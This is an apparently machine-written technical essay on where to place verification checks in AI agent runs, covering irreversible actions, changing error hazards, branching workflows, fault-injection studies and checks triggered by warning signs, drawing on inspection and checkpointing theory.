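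The interval formula limits the loss from an error to the work in one segment. A payment to the wrong person causes a further loss that no later check can reduce. Let H be the harm from taking an irreversible action when something is wrong, measured in steps of work, and let p be the probability that something is wrong just before the action. Leaving aside false rejections, a check immediately before the action is worthwhile if

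d × p × H > V.

In the standard case, p is 18% after ten unchecked steps, so a perfect check is worthwhile if the harm exceeds about 11 steps of work. Even one step after the last check, it is worthwhile if the harm exceeds 100 steps of work. A wrong payment or a deleted database can easily do more harm than that. A check therefore belongs just before any irreversible action that could do serious harm, even where the interval formula would not place one. Zhou and colleagues likewise suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

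Following the rule adds little work when there are few such actions. If the standard run must include one check at a fixed point and the agent spaces the others as well as possible, the expected work rises from 88 steps to at most 90, wherever that point is.

The check must also cover the action itself. An agent can get every earlier step right and still address a message to the wrong person. It should prepare the message, run the check on the recipient and text, and only then send it. If several irreversible actions can wait, the agent can prepare them all and run one check on the whole group.

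Some outside effects can be offset, though not undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026) calls actions with such effects compensatable and gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. If offsetting a mistake takes only three steps, H is 3 and a two-step check after ten unchecked steps isn't worthwhile. The agent needs this information before it acts. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that plans a recovery sequence before a tool call runs, so that a reviewer can inspect the sequence.

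Rollback can add to the harm. An agent that returns to a checkpoint from before a payment may have no memory of the payment and make it again. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) mentions an earlier system, ACRFence, that records irreversible effects and uses the record to restrict what the agent may retry after a rollback. Such a record must be stored outside the state that rollback restores.

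## Error rates that change during a run

In the rollback formulas, every step has the same error rate. But an agent may get worse during a run because its history grows longer, or better because it has learned how the files and tools behave. The best placement of checks depends on the hazard, which is the error rate at a given step among runs that have had no errors before it. A constant hazard is the ε of the earlier formulas. If the hazard changes, even spacing is no longer the best plan, although it is only slightly worse unless the change is large. Mistaking some other pattern for a changing hazard is a more serious danger.

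### Inspecting equipment that ages

Reliability engineers studied this problem for equipment on standby, such as an emergency generator that can fail without anyone noticing. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published the standard model in 1963. In their model, a unit fails at a random time, and only an inspection reveals the failure. Each inspection costs c₁, and each unit of time between the failure and its discovery costs c₂. Inspections take no time, are never wrong and don't change the hazard rate. The planner chooses inspection times T₁, T₂ and so on to minimise the expected cost up to discovery.

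Suppose the planner moves inspection number k later by a short time δ. If the unit has failed since the previous inspection, the discovery comes later and costs c₂δ more. If the unit fails during δ itself, inspection k now catches the failure, which saves another inspection and the wait until T_(k+1). In the best schedule these effects balance, which gives

T_(k+1) − T_k = [F(T_k) − F(T_(k−1))]/f(T_k) − c₁/c₂,

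where F(t) is the probability of failure by time t and f(t) is its density. Each gap follows from the one before, so only T₁ is unknown. The planner guesses it, computes the rest, and tries an earlier T₁ if any gap grows or a later one if any gap turns negative. This works for a broad class of lifetimes with a rising hazard.

Keller (1974), in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, avoided the trial and error by replacing the list of times with an inspection density n(t), the number of checks per unit of time. The gap between checks is then about 1/n, and a failure waits half a gap for its discovery. With hazard h, the cost per unit of time is

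c₁n + c₂h/(2n),

which is lowest at n = √(c₂h/(2c₁)). The first check goes where the accumulated density reaches one, the second where it reaches two, and so on. Keller also gave a schedule that minimises the worst-case cost when the planner does not know the probability of failure.

The textbook chapter *Inspection Policies* compares the two methods for a unit with an average life of about 443 hours and a failure rate that grows in proportion to its age. An inspection costs as much as ten hours of undetected failure.

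| Hours before inspection | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact schedule | 206 | 102 | 85 | 75 | 69 |
| Inspection density | 178 | 105 | 88 | 78 | 72 |

The density schedule puts the first inspection too early because the hazard changes a lot during the long first gap, but its later gaps closely match those of the exact optimum. Kaio and Osaki (1988) found in *Inspection policies* that, in a similar example with a different lifetime distribution, the density schedule cost less than 0.5% more than the exact optimum. They recommend using whichever method is convenient.

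### The same rule for rollback

With full rollback and a check every k steps, the overhead per step is V/k + hk, as for silent errors at a constant rate. If the hazard changes slowly, the planner can minimise this separately at each point in the run, which gives

k = √(V/h).

The interval is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the hazard. With V = 2, the interval falls from about 14 steps to 7 as the hazard rises from 0.01 to 0.04. Subtracting V/2, as in the formula for a constant error rate, gives 13 and 6. Ling, Mi and Lin proved the square-root relation for crashes in *A Variational Calculus Approach to Optimal Checkpoint Placement* (2001).

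Uneven spacing saves little work if the hazard rises steadily from 0.01 to 0.04 over the standard run of 60 steps. By Raviv's formula, a schedule with gaps of 12, 10, 9, 8, 8, 7 and 6 steps takes 91.5 steps of work, and eight checks spaced as evenly as possible take 91.8. A planner who measured the hazard only at the start of the run, and so checked every 12 steps throughout, would need 95.4. In this example, knowing the average hazard saves more work than knowing how the hazard changes during the run.

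Spacing checks by the local rule saves little unless the hazard varies a great deal. Even spacing, at the best interval, has an overhead of about 2√V times the square root of the average hazard, while the local rule's overhead is about 2√V times the average of the square roots. If the hazard were 0.002 in the first half of the run and 0.05 in the second, the local rule would save about 17% of the overhead. For the steady rise from 0.01 to 0.04, it saves only 1% or 2%. The saving was also small in an example by Ling and colleagues, in which a system failed every 60 hours on average, with a rising hazard, and each save took a minute. The best uneven schedule lost 1.47 hours per failure, and the best even one lost 1.51.

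Raviv's network needs no approximation at all, because each arc can use the error rates and costs of the particular steps it covers.

### Patterns that resemble a rising or falling hazard

Step-by-step error rates from agent runs can change for several reasons, and most of them do not justify moving the checks towards the end.

| What happens | Error rate in runs still free of error | Error rate in all runs | Best fixed schedule with rollback |
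|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard rises | rises | rises | closer checks late in the run |
| One mistake leads to others | constant | rises | even spacing |
| Easy and hard tasks are mixed | falls | constant | even spacing |

The last two rows assume that each individual task has a constant hazard. The constant rate in the bottom row also requires that mistakes don't affect later steps.

Suppose an agent gets 2% of its steps wrong while its work is still right, but half of them wrong after a first mistake. At step 60, about 30% of unchecked runs are still free of error, so the share of correct steps across all runs has fallen from 98% to 65%, even though the hazard has stayed at 2%. Under full rollback with a perfect check, the later mistakes add no rework, because the agent discards the whole segment however many mistakes it contains. If the agent repairs its work instead, there is more to repair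 the longer an error goes unnoticed. That is a reason to check more often throughout the run, not just near the end.

A mixture of tasks has the opposite effect on runs that are still free of error. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 0.01 and the other half a constant hazard of 0.05. At the first step, the average is 0.030. After 50 steps, 61% of the runs on easy tasks are still free of error, compared with 8% of the runs on hard tasks. Easy tasks now make up 89% of the error-free group, and its hazard is

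0.89 × 0.01 + 0.11 × 0.05 ≈ 0.015.

No run has become any safer. The hard tasks have dropped out.

With rollback, however, hard tasks stay in. The agent redoes every failed segment until it passes, so half of the runs that reach step 50 are still on hard tasks, and their average error rate is still 0.03. A planner who took the fall from 0.030 to 0.015 at face value would space the late checks too widely for those runs. The best single interval for this mixture is about seven steps, at a cost of around 97 steps for every 60. If the planner could tell the tasks apart beforehand, intervals of 13 steps for easy tasks and five for hard ones would lower the average to about 94. (Passed checks are also evidence that a task is easy, but only a schedule that adapts during the run can use this.)

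When runs have different but constant hazards, the pooled hazard can fall over the course of the runs but cannot rise. If the hazard rises among runs that have had no errors so far, some runs are becoming more error-prone, whether because the agent deteriorates or because later steps are harder.

### What agent runs show

Ord's half-life model assumes a constant hazard, but Zhao showed that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot confirm this. A steeper drop on long tasks is ambiguous too. In *Beyond pass@1*, the average partial-credit score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 on those that take two hours or more. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. These figures do not show how the error rate changes within a run, because they compare different tasks, and the long software tasks involve larger changes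 to the code. But the contrast between software engineering and document processing suggests that one hazard curve will not fit all agents.

Sinha and colleagues reported more direct evidence in 2025 that mistakes lead to further mistakes. Language models made more errors when the experimenters planted errors in their earlier answers. This also happened with larger models, but mostly not with models that reason before answering. Earlier mistakes can therefore lower accuracy late in a run even if the hazard is constant.

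*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports a rising hazard in a study of 10,664 runs by nine models on four synthetic tasks, including tracking account balances, following a variable through a series of assignments, and editing a string. In the longer runs, the share of correct steps fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. But these shares do not measure a hazard, because they include steps taken after a first mistake, from which the models rarely recovered.

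Constant hazards can produce these same numbers. Suppose that 44% of 30-step runs never go wrong. In the rest, each step has a 28% chance of going wrong, and after a mistake every later step counts as wrong. Across all runs, the average share of correct steps is then 0.58 in the first third and 0.44 in the last. The example shows that the two averages are not enough to establish a rising hazard, though it is not a realistic description of Mittal's runs, since their first error tended to come about a third of the way through.

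Mittal's projections for longer tasks have a related problem. The paper gives an average success rate per step of r = 0.61 and projects a success rate of 0.42 for tasks of eight steps and 0.24 for tasks of 100. If r were 0.61 for every model and task, the success rate would be 0.61^8 ≈ 0.02 for eight steps and practically zero for 100. The projections probably average the success rates of separate models and tasks, some of which have almost no errors, which would be the mixture effect again. The projected figures imply an error rate of about 10% per step over the first eight steps but only 0.3% per step between steps 30 and 100, so the implied hazard falls rather than rises.

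Better evidence comes from the study's fourth task, in which the agent follows a hidden chain for a set number of hops and learns where to go next only by inspecting the current node. The first half of a 16-hop chain is like an eight-hop chain, so dividing the success rate at 16 hops by the rate at eight approximates the chance of completing the second half after a correct first half, which does depend on the hazard. The averages for the three largest models, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, are as follows.

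| Length of chain | Average success rate | Implied error rate per hop |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hops | 98% | 0.6% over hops 1 to 4 |
| 8 hops | 74% | 7% over hops 5 to 8 |
| 16 hops | 13% | 19% over hops 9 to 16 |

Mixing models cannot explain this rise, so the hazard probably did increase for these models on this task, but the cause is less clear. A model that loses count of its hops would fail in the same way without getting worse at each inspection. Output that the program could not read, an error that a harness can detect at once, also affected 21% of all runs in the study and became more common with length. The success rates are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, so each is probably based on about 15 runs.

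The results also depend on the models tested, most of which date from 2024. The coding agent that Zou and colleagues studied could not have had an error rate of 19% per step, because it solved about three quarters of its tasks in runs averaging 46 steps. A more capable model's hazard might stay low for much longer before rising, or might not rise at all.

A proper hazard estimate counts only the first event in each run. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) does this for 84,540 runs by eight models, using a version of the marshmallow test from psychology. At each of 20 steps, the model could take a small reward and end the run or keep waiting for a larger one. Models took the small reward at the first step in 6.2% of runs, and the rate then averaged about 0.7% per step.

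The shape of the hazard differed between models. It was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, spiked early for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-3.1, and peaked once early and once late for Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small. The models played different characters, and the odds of giving in at any step were 8.65 times as high for a child as for an adult, so some of the early spike may be a mixture effect. Giving up a commitment also differs from making a mistake in a piece of work. The study is more useful as an example of how to measure a hazard than as evidence about where a coding agent needs checks.

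None of this justifies a general rule of placing checks closer together towards the end of a run. Spacing checks evenly, based on the average hazard over the whole run, is a sensible default until someone has counted first errors for the agent and tasks in question. If the hazard then turns out to have quadrupled during a 60-step run, even spacing will have added less than one step of work.

### Whether a passed check renews the agent

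So far, the hazard has depended on how far the run has got, and checks have not changed it. If each check instead returned the agent to its initial hazard, evenly spaced checks would be best again, because every segment would start from the same condition. *Inspection Policies* assumes that a standby generator is as good as new after every inspection or repair, and so schedules inspections at a constant interval.

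Renewal could save work. In the example where the hazard rises from 0.01 to 0.04, suppose the agent gets a fresh context after each passed check, containing the verified state but none of the history, and that this returns the hazard to 0.01. Six segments of ten steps then take 81.5 steps of work, ten fewer than the best schedule without renewal. There would still be a net saving if setting up each fresh context took less than about 1.7 steps of work.

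A check by itself, however, examines the agent's work but doesn't change the agent. Factories distinguish between inspecting an item and restoring the machine that made it. *Optimal and heuristic inspection schedules for multistage production systems* (Rabinowitz and Emmons, 1997) models production stages that break down with a fixed probability in each period and stay broken until an inspector examines and restores them. *An Approximation Approach for an Integrated Part Quality Inspection and Preventive Maintenance* (Rezaei-Malek, Siadat and colleagues, 2018) plans item inspections and machine maintenance together, because maintenance changes the defect rates that the inspection plan depends on.

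An agent can deteriorate in a similar way if it misunderstands something about the task. Suppose it gets 1% of steps wrong while it understands the task and 20% once it does not, and that a misunderstanding has a 2% chance of arising at each step. Although these rates are constant, the hazard rises from 1% to about 2.7% after ten steps without an error and levels off near 3%. By then, about one in ten of the runs still free of error contains a misunderstanding. Even a perfect check passes these runs, because their work so far is correct. Only a step that removes the misunderstanding restores the initial hazard, and a summary that the agent writes for its own fresh context might well carry the misunderstanding over.

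Mittal's experiment suggests that shortening the context can lower the success rate. Some runs kept the full history, while others performed the same number of operations with only a window of recent history and a carried-over state. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history and by 0.50 with the shortened history. Runs with the full history also succeeded more often at every length. Mittal suggests that shortening the history removed earlier reasoning that the models still needed. These results count against the idea that a long context caused the decline in success on these tasks.

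The result does not rule out renewal after a check, because the paper does not describe any verification of the state before the models carried it over. Any error in the state would have stayed there, and the history that might have exposed it was gone. But a fresh context for every call did no harm in the million-step puzzle by Meyerson and colleagues, because the short prompt contained everything the model needed. Software tasks rarely have such a small, complete state, since the reasons for earlier decisions may matter later. Adding a memory of earlier events does not necessarily solve this. In *Beyond pass@1*, an agent with such a memory did no better on long tasks with any of the ten models, and often did worse.

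Rolling back to a checkpoint can renew the agent in a different way, if the agent removes the failed attempt from its context along with the mistakes that could lead to more mistakes. If it keeps a full record of the attempt, those mistakes stay in its context. A short note on what went wrong is probably a reasonable compromise. This fits with the experiments by Zhuang and colleagues, where agents that returned to a checkpoint with notes were successful.

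Fallible checks complicate renewal even when the hazard is constant, because work that has passed may still be wrong. Kaio and Osaki showed that the first interval should then be longer than the rest, which are all equal. The first is longer because the start is the only time the planner knows that everything is in order. In their example, the hazard is 0.02 per unit of time, and inspections miss 10% of failures but never raise a false alarm. The first inspection should come after 15.1 units of time and later ones every 13.4 units. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* (Parmigiani, 1996) gives an exact solution for checks that take time and can be wrong, whatever the shape of the hazard.

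An experiment could show whether a fresh context lowers a particular agent's error rate. The experimenter would run the agent from the same verified checkpoint late in a run, many times with its full history and many times with a fresh context, and measure how soon the first error occurs. If the agent does better with a fresh context, the best time to switch is just after a passed check, when the state is least likely to contain an error.

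## Branching and merging work

So far, every run has been a line in which each step builds on the one before. But many tasks branch. A factory makes a pump's motor and casing separately before joining them, and a team of agents can research several questions at once before one of them writes the report. Mandroli and colleagues distinguish serial lines from assembly systems, in which branches merge but each stage passes its output to only one other stage, and from general networks, in which work can also split. Of the 58 papers they reviewed, 49 cover serial lines, four cover assembly systems and six cover other networks. (One paper counts twice.)

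*A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning* (Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2018) attributes this imbalance to the mathematics, since it is easy to model how defects spread along a line but hard to trace a defect to its origin once branches have merged.

### Why merging breaks the shortest-route method

With the method in *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort*, a planner can calculate the cost of a segment of a line knowing only where the last inspection was. Where branches merge, the planner needs to know the last inspection point on every branch. If each branch has ten operations, that point has 11 possible positions, including the start of the branch. Two branches then have 11 × 11 = 121 combinations, and ten branches have about 26 billion.

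The planner can't avoid this by evaluating each branch separately, because the value of inspecting one branch depends on the others. Suppose a product needs ten parts, each part is defective 10% of the time, and one defective part ruins the product. If someone inspects the other nine parts and replaces the bad ones, inspecting the tenth prevents ten ruined products in every hundred. If nobody inspects the other nine, inspecting the tenth prevents only about four, because most products would be ruined anyway.

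Dynamic programming can still handle assembly systems if it keeps more information about each branch. For example, the planner can calculate the lowest cost of delivering parts from a branch at each defect probability. These cost curves are all the planner needs to know about the branches when they merge. Of the four assembly papers that Mandroli and colleagues list, three use dynamic programming and the fourth uses heuristics, which search for a good plan but may not find the best one.

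If one stage supplies two branches, the same defect can appear on both, so the branches are not independent when they merge again. None of the six papers on general networks uses dynamic programming.

*Optimal Screening Plans for Nonserial Production Systems* (Britney, 1972) gives a method for general networks. It uses an absorbing Markov chain to follow defective items through the network. In such a chain, items move between states with fixed probabilities until they reach a final state, where they stay. In a factory, one state could be "defective, after operation 3", and the final states could be "shipped good" and "shipped defective".

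If the matrix Q contains the probabilities of moving between states that are not final, then (I − Q)^(−1), where I is the identity matrix, gives the average number of times an item visits each state. The planner can use these numbers to add up the costs of inspection, repair and missed defects. The calculation also works for loops. If a test sends 20% of items back through an operation each time, the average item goes through it 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times.

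Britney also proved that if the cost is quasi-concave, the cheapest plan still inspects either all items or none at each point. Quasi-concave means that a compromise between two plans never costs less than the cheaper of the two. The same result holds when inspectors make mistakes, except that the cheapest plan may inspect all items more than once at some points. The result can fail if inspection capacity is limited or if the factory keeps inspected and uninspected items apart.

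Britney used branch and bound to choose among the remaining plans. This method makes the decision for one station at a time and calculates the least that any completion of the partial plan could cost. If it has already found a complete plan that costs less than this minimum, it discards all those completions at once. This often saves a lot of work, but in the worst case the method must still go through most of the 2^n plans.

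### Two branches of ten steps

Suppose two agents each take ten steps in parallel, with a 2% error rate per step, and a later step needs both results. Each branch is right with probability s = 0.98^10 ≈ 0.82. Each check is perfect and costs V.

A single check after the merge that can only accept or reject the whole sends both branches back after a failure. Both are right with probability s², so the expected cost is

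(20 + V)/s².

With a check on each branch before the merge, each agent repeats only its own work, at a total cost of

2(10 + V)/s.

Separate checks are cheaper when

V < 20(1 − s)/(2s − 1) ≈ 5.8.

This is the same limit as for a check in the middle of a 20-step line, because running the two halves at the same time doesn't change the total amount of work.

The comparison changes if the later check can identify the branch that failed. Each agent then repeats its work only until its own branch is right, as with separate checks, which takes 20/s ≈ 24.5 steps in total. The late check runs until both branches pass, which takes 2/s − 1/(s(2 − s)) ≈ 1.41 runs on average. If it takes the same effort V as a check on one branch, the total is 24.5 + 1.41V, compared with 24.5 + 2.45V for separate checks. But the late check has twice as much work to cover, and separate checks take less effort overall if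 it needs more than about 1.7 times the effort of a branch check.

The table gives the expected cost in steps when every check costs two steps, for two branches and for ten.

| Checks | Two branches | Ten branches |
|---|---|---|
| One after the merge, all branches redone | 33 | 769 |
| One on each branch | 29 | 147 |
| One after the merge, only failed branches redone | 27 | 127 |

A check that can't locate the error is extremely wasteful with ten branches, because all ten are right only 13% of the time. A test suite that reports failures by module might locate the error, but a judge that gives a whole report one score does not.

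The merge can also go wrong, for example when two correct changes to a program conflict. Suppose merging takes one step with the usual error rate and needs a final check in any case. Adding a check on each branch is then worthwhile only if a check takes less work than 3.4 steps. If the final check shows whether the merge or a particular branch went wrong, the limit falls to about 0.2 steps. Good diagnosis at the end can therefore replace most checks on the branches, as long as nothing irreversible happens before it.

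### When the slowest branch sets the pace

When branches run in parallel, elapsed time matters as well as total work, because the merge has to wait for the slowest branch. If the two branch checks can run at the same time, they never take longer on average than a single post-merge check that sends both branches back, whatever V is. With V = 2 and one unit of time per step, the branch checks take 17 units, compared with 18 for the single check.

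Waiting for the slowest branch also affects how often to check within each branch. A single ten-step branch with a two-step check at the end takes 14.7 units on average, and adding a second check halfway raises this to 15.5. But if ten such branches run in parallel and the next step needs all of them, the extra check lowers the average wait from 26.7 units to 21.9. With ten branches, at least one usually fails, and the extra check limits how much that branch has to repeat.

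Bautista-Gomez and colleagues give a larger example with crashes. A program has 300 parallel tasks that each take ten hours, and each has a 0.5% chance of failing during that time. For a single task, Young's formula gives an interval of about 20 hours between saves, so the task would not save before the end. But without intermediate saves, the expected time until all 300 finish is more than 14 hours. Four intermediate saves per task, each taking six minutes, reduce it to less than 12.75 hours.

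### Choosing which tasks to save

A workflow is a program made of separate tasks with dependencies between them. In the version Bautista-Gomez and colleagues describe, the program can save its state only when a task ends, so the planner has to choose which tasks' outputs to save. The usual practice is to save all of them. After a failure, the program then has to repeat only the task that was running, but the saves take too long if there are millions of very short tasks. Saving nothing removes this overhead, but a single failure can then force the program to repeat many earlier tasks.

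For a chain of tasks, dynamic programming finds the best compromise. *Two-level checkpointing and partial verifications for linear task graphs* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues) extends this method to chains with two kinds of save and two kinds of error. The number of calculations grows with the fourth power of the number of tasks, or with the sixth power if the plan can include checks that miss some errors. A missed error wastes work until a later check finds it, so the algorithm needs the positions of the later checks to evaluate an earlier one.

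Programs that repeat the same chain of tasks thousands of times can use a simpler rule. The program saves at the end of the first task that brings the work since the last save above Young's interval. According to Bautista-Gomez and colleagues, this rule performs satisfactorily in a wide range of cases. An agent whose steps differ in length could apply the same rule to checks, using its own best interval between them.

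Merging makes the problem much harder. Choosing the order of tasks and where to save is NP-complete for simple graphs in which several tasks feed into one, even if only one task can run at a time. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly for every large graph. If tasks run in parallel, even calculating the expected time of a given plan is #P-complete, which is probably harder, because the finishing time depends on the longest path through the graph and random delays can make almost any path the longest.

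These results matter less for small graphs. With 12 tasks, there are only 4,096 ways to choose which to check, and a computer can simulate each of them thousands of times. Not knowing the probabilities to put into the simulation is usually a bigger problem for an agent team.

### Planting faults to find where checks matter

The graph may also be unknown in advance. Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, distinguish agent workflows with a fixed structure from those that a system selects, generates or changes for a particular run. If a language model plans the workflow after the task arrives, nobody can optimise the checks for that graph beforehand, so placing them requires a rule that works on unfamiliar graphs.

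Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, derived such a rule at Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin. In their workflows, each node of the graph is a subtask that a language model carries out, sometimes with tools. To find out where errors do the most harm, they planted faults, a technique that can also measure how well a check works. The procedure for each node was as follows:

1. Run the whole workflow normally and score the final result.
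2. Introduce a fault at the chosen node.
3. Rerun everything that depends on that node.
4. Score the new final result and record how much it has changed.

The node's sensitivity score is the average change over many faults. Ro and colleagues used three kinds of fault, in proportions taken from an earlier study of failures in multi-agent systems. About 53% of the faults replaced the node's output with a faulty one, 29% altered its instructions, and 19% removed some or all of the context from earlier nodes. They set the models' sampling temperature to zero so that random variation in the answers would not be mistaken for an effect of the faults. The experiment covered more than 100 graphs and 15,000 runs.

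Faults at the final node did the most harm, followed by faults at the initial nodes. Faults at intermediate nodes did the least, because later nodes could often correct them. Nodes with more inputs were more sensitive, but the number of outputs made little or no difference.

These results contradict the compounding formula for intermediate nodes, because the formula assumes that errors are never corrected. If later nodes correct half of a node's errors, checking that node prevents only half as many wrong results as the formula implies. Errors at the start are more serious because a misread instruction can affect everything that follows. This is consistent with the benefit of early handoff checks in the four-agent chain that Singh and Pawar studied.

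The findings imply that if the budget allows k checks, the first check should go to the final node, the second to the initial node, and the rest to the intermediate nodes with the most inputs. Suppose that one agent interprets a request, three others research parts of it, a fifth combines their results and a sixth writes the answer. Three checks would go to the sixth, first and fifth agents, in that order, leaving the three researchers unchecked.

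### What the sensitivity score leaves out

The score measures how much harm an error does if it happens, whereas the value of a check also depends on how often errors happen and how many of them the check catches. If S is the sensitivity of a node, a check on that node's own errors improves the expected result by about

ε × d × S,

where ε is the error rate of the node as a whole. For example, a final node that only formats the answer might have ε = 0.001 and S = 0.9, while a node that combines several findings has ε = 0.05 and S = 0.3. With equally good checks, the one on the combining node is worth about 17 times as much, although the rule would put the final node first. This changes if the final check compares the answer with the original request, because it can then catch errors from earlier nodes as well.

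The score also leaves out wasted work. An error before a split may do no more harm to the final result than any other error, but if the agents have to roll back, it wastes the work on every branch. If ten steps feed two branches of ten steps each, and a single check at the end sends everything back, an extra check before the split reduces the expected total work as long as the check takes less work than about 14 steps. With only one branch after the check, the limit is 5.8 steps. A planner who wants to limit rework should therefore give splits more weight than Sherlock's rule gives them.

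In tests with the same budget for checks, the rule led to higher final accuracy than placing checks at random or spacing them evenly. This comparison is the most direct evidence for the rule, because all three methods chose the type of check the same way.

Sherlock as a whole raised accuracy by 18.3% on average compared with no checks. That figure also depends on the checks themselves, which could revise a node's output as well as judge it. One available check used a 70-billion-parameter model to criticise the answers of the main model, which had 8 billion, so some of the gain may come from using a stronger model. More capable agents may also correct a different share of each other's errors, and a planner would have to repeat the fault experiment to find out.

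Checks also cost 26.0% less with Sherlock than with AFlow, which searches for a good workflow by trying many variants. Ro and colleagues attribute this mainly to how Sherlock chooses a type of check for each node. A small model, trained on past results, predicts which check best balances accuracy gains against cost. The choice matters because a single check can cost up to 53 times as much as the work it covers, and the more expensive checks were not always better.

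### Running ahead while a check is pending

A check delays a run if the next step has to wait for the result. Sherlock avoids some of this delay with speculative execution, in which later nodes start work on the unchecked output while the check runs. If the check confirms the output, the workflow keeps their work. If the check changes the output, the workflow discards that work and restarts the later nodes with the corrected version.

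Let m be the probability that the check leaves the output as it was. Ro and colleagues calculate the expected waste as

(1 − m) × (cost of the nodes that ran ahead, including their checks).

Only nodes that can finish before the verdict arrives may start, and the user can set a further limit on the extra cost.

Running ahead saves time whenever the output passes. When it fails, the later nodes have wasted some work, but no time is lost, because they would otherwise have been waiting. Running ahead therefore pays if

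m × (value of an hour saved) > (1 − m) × (cost of an hour's work).

After ten steps with a 2% error rate each, a perfect check passes the work with probability 0.82. Running ahead of the check then pays if an hour saved is worth more than about 22% of the cost of an hour of the agent's work. If the check also rejects 10% of correct work, this threshold rises to 36%. In Sherlock's tests, checks often left 60% to 80% or more of outputs unchanged for coding, mathematics and following instructions, but some left only 10% to 13% unchanged on tasks that involved tools. At 10%, an hour saved would have to be worth nine times the cost of an hour of work.

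In the standard run of 60 steps with a two-step check every ten steps, running ahead cuts the expected time from 88 units to 78 and adds only about two steps of wasted work. It also makes frequent checks more attractive when speed matters, because checks that pass no longer cause a delay, except for the last one. Checking every two steps would cut the time to 67 units but raise the total work to about 127 steps.

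The savings in Sherlock were larger, partly because a check took up to 29 times as long as the work it covered. Running ahead cut the average time to a fully checked result by 48.7% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and by 21.9% and 30.6% on the other two sets of tasks.

A check may change an answer's wording but not its meaning, in which case the later work can be kept. Such cases can be difficult to detect. For tasks that involved tools or following instructions, Ro and colleagues found that a simple measure of shared word sequences predicted fairly well whether two answers were equivalent. For code and mathematics, none of the simple measures they tried was useful, so Sherlock discards the later work after any revision.

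Actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a message or making a payment, still have to wait for the verdict.

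## Fixed schedules and checks triggered by warning signs

A fixed schedule sets the position of every check before the run starts, using average error rates. A triggered policy places checks during the run, based on what has happened so far. It might add a check after a tool returns an unexpected result and skip one when everything looks normal.

Researchers have studied such policies for factories too. Chevalier and Wein mention a 1992 paper by Villalobos and colleagues on a dynamic inspection problem, in which an item's inspection at one stage can depend on its results at earlier stages.

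An agent's check results can guide later checks in the same way. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks, with error rates of 1% and 5% per step, the best single interval was about seven steps. A run that fails its first check is on a hard task with probability 0.82, and the next check should come after about six steps. A run that passes five checks in a row is on an easy task with probability 0.81, and the interval can widen to about ten steps. The gain is small because even knowing the task type from the start saved only about three steps out of 97.

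### The probability that the work is already wrong

Signs that appear between checks can be evidence about the work itself. To use them, the harness can track p, the probability that the work is already wrong. Eppen and Hurst tracked this probability for items on a production line. After a perfect check passes, p is zero. Each unchecked step then raises it to p + (1 − p)ε, so after ten steps in the standard case it is 0.18.

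Suppose a warning sign appears with probability u if the work is wrong and s if it is right. By Bayes' rule, seeing the sign multiplies the odds that the work is wrong, p/(1 − p), by u/s, and not seeing it multiplies them by (1 − u)/(1 − s).

For example, if the sign appears in 60% of flawed runs and 10% of sound ones, seeing it multiplies the odds that a run is flawed by six. After ten steps those odds are 0.22, so seeing the sign raises p, the probability of a flaw, to 0.57. Not seeing it multiplies the odds by 0.44, which lowers p to 0.09.

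The harness then compares the cost of a check with the expected loss from waiting. Suppose the next scheduled check is w steps away and the agent redoes failed work from the first error. If the work is already wrong, the agent will have to redo those w steps as well. An extra check now is therefore worthwhile if

d × p × w > V.

With a perfect check that costs two steps, and ten steps to go until the next one, the sign decides what to do:

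| After ten unchecked steps | Probability that the work is wrong | Expected loss from waiting, in steps | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign available | 0.18 | 1.8 | wait |
| Sign appears | 0.57 | 5.7 | check |
| Sign does not appear | 0.09 | 0.9 | wait |

Full rollback adds another loss from waiting. If the work is still right, a check now would secure the k steps since the last checkpoint, whereas an error during the wait would destroy them. This adds about (1 − p) × k × (the chance of an error in the next w steps). After ten unchecked steps with ten more to go, the total loss is above two steps whether or not the sign appears, so the agent should check either way. With five steps to go, the loss is 3.3 steps if the sign appears and 1.3 if it does not, so the agent should check only if it appears. If one of the coming steps is irreversible, the loss also includes its expected harm.

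### What a warning sign is worth

Suppose the agent would wait if it had no sign, as in the table. An extra check triggered by the sign saves w steps if the work is wrong and costs V either way. The average gain per decision is therefore

u × p × (w − V) − s × (1 − p) × V.

The next table applies this to signs of different quality, again after ten unchecked steps with ten to go.

| Appears in flawed runs | Appears in sound runs | Probability of an error once it appears | Steps saved per decision |
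|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.57 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.31 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.18 | 0 |

A sign that appears equally often in flawed and sound runs is useless because it leaves p unchanged. An informative sign is also useless if it can't change the decision. With the 60% sign, the loss from waiting is either 5.7 or 0.9 steps, depending on whether the sign appears. If a check takes more work than 5.7 steps, the agent should wait in both cases, and if it takes less than 0.9, the agent should check in both cases.

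*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a similar result for checks. Suppose that acting on wrong work does 100 steps of harm and not acting does five. After ten unchecked steps, passing a check with d = 0.7 and f = 0.1 lowers p from 18% to 7%. The expected harm from acting is then seven steps, which is more than five, so the agent should not act even if the check passes. Running the check is a waste because neither result would change the decision.

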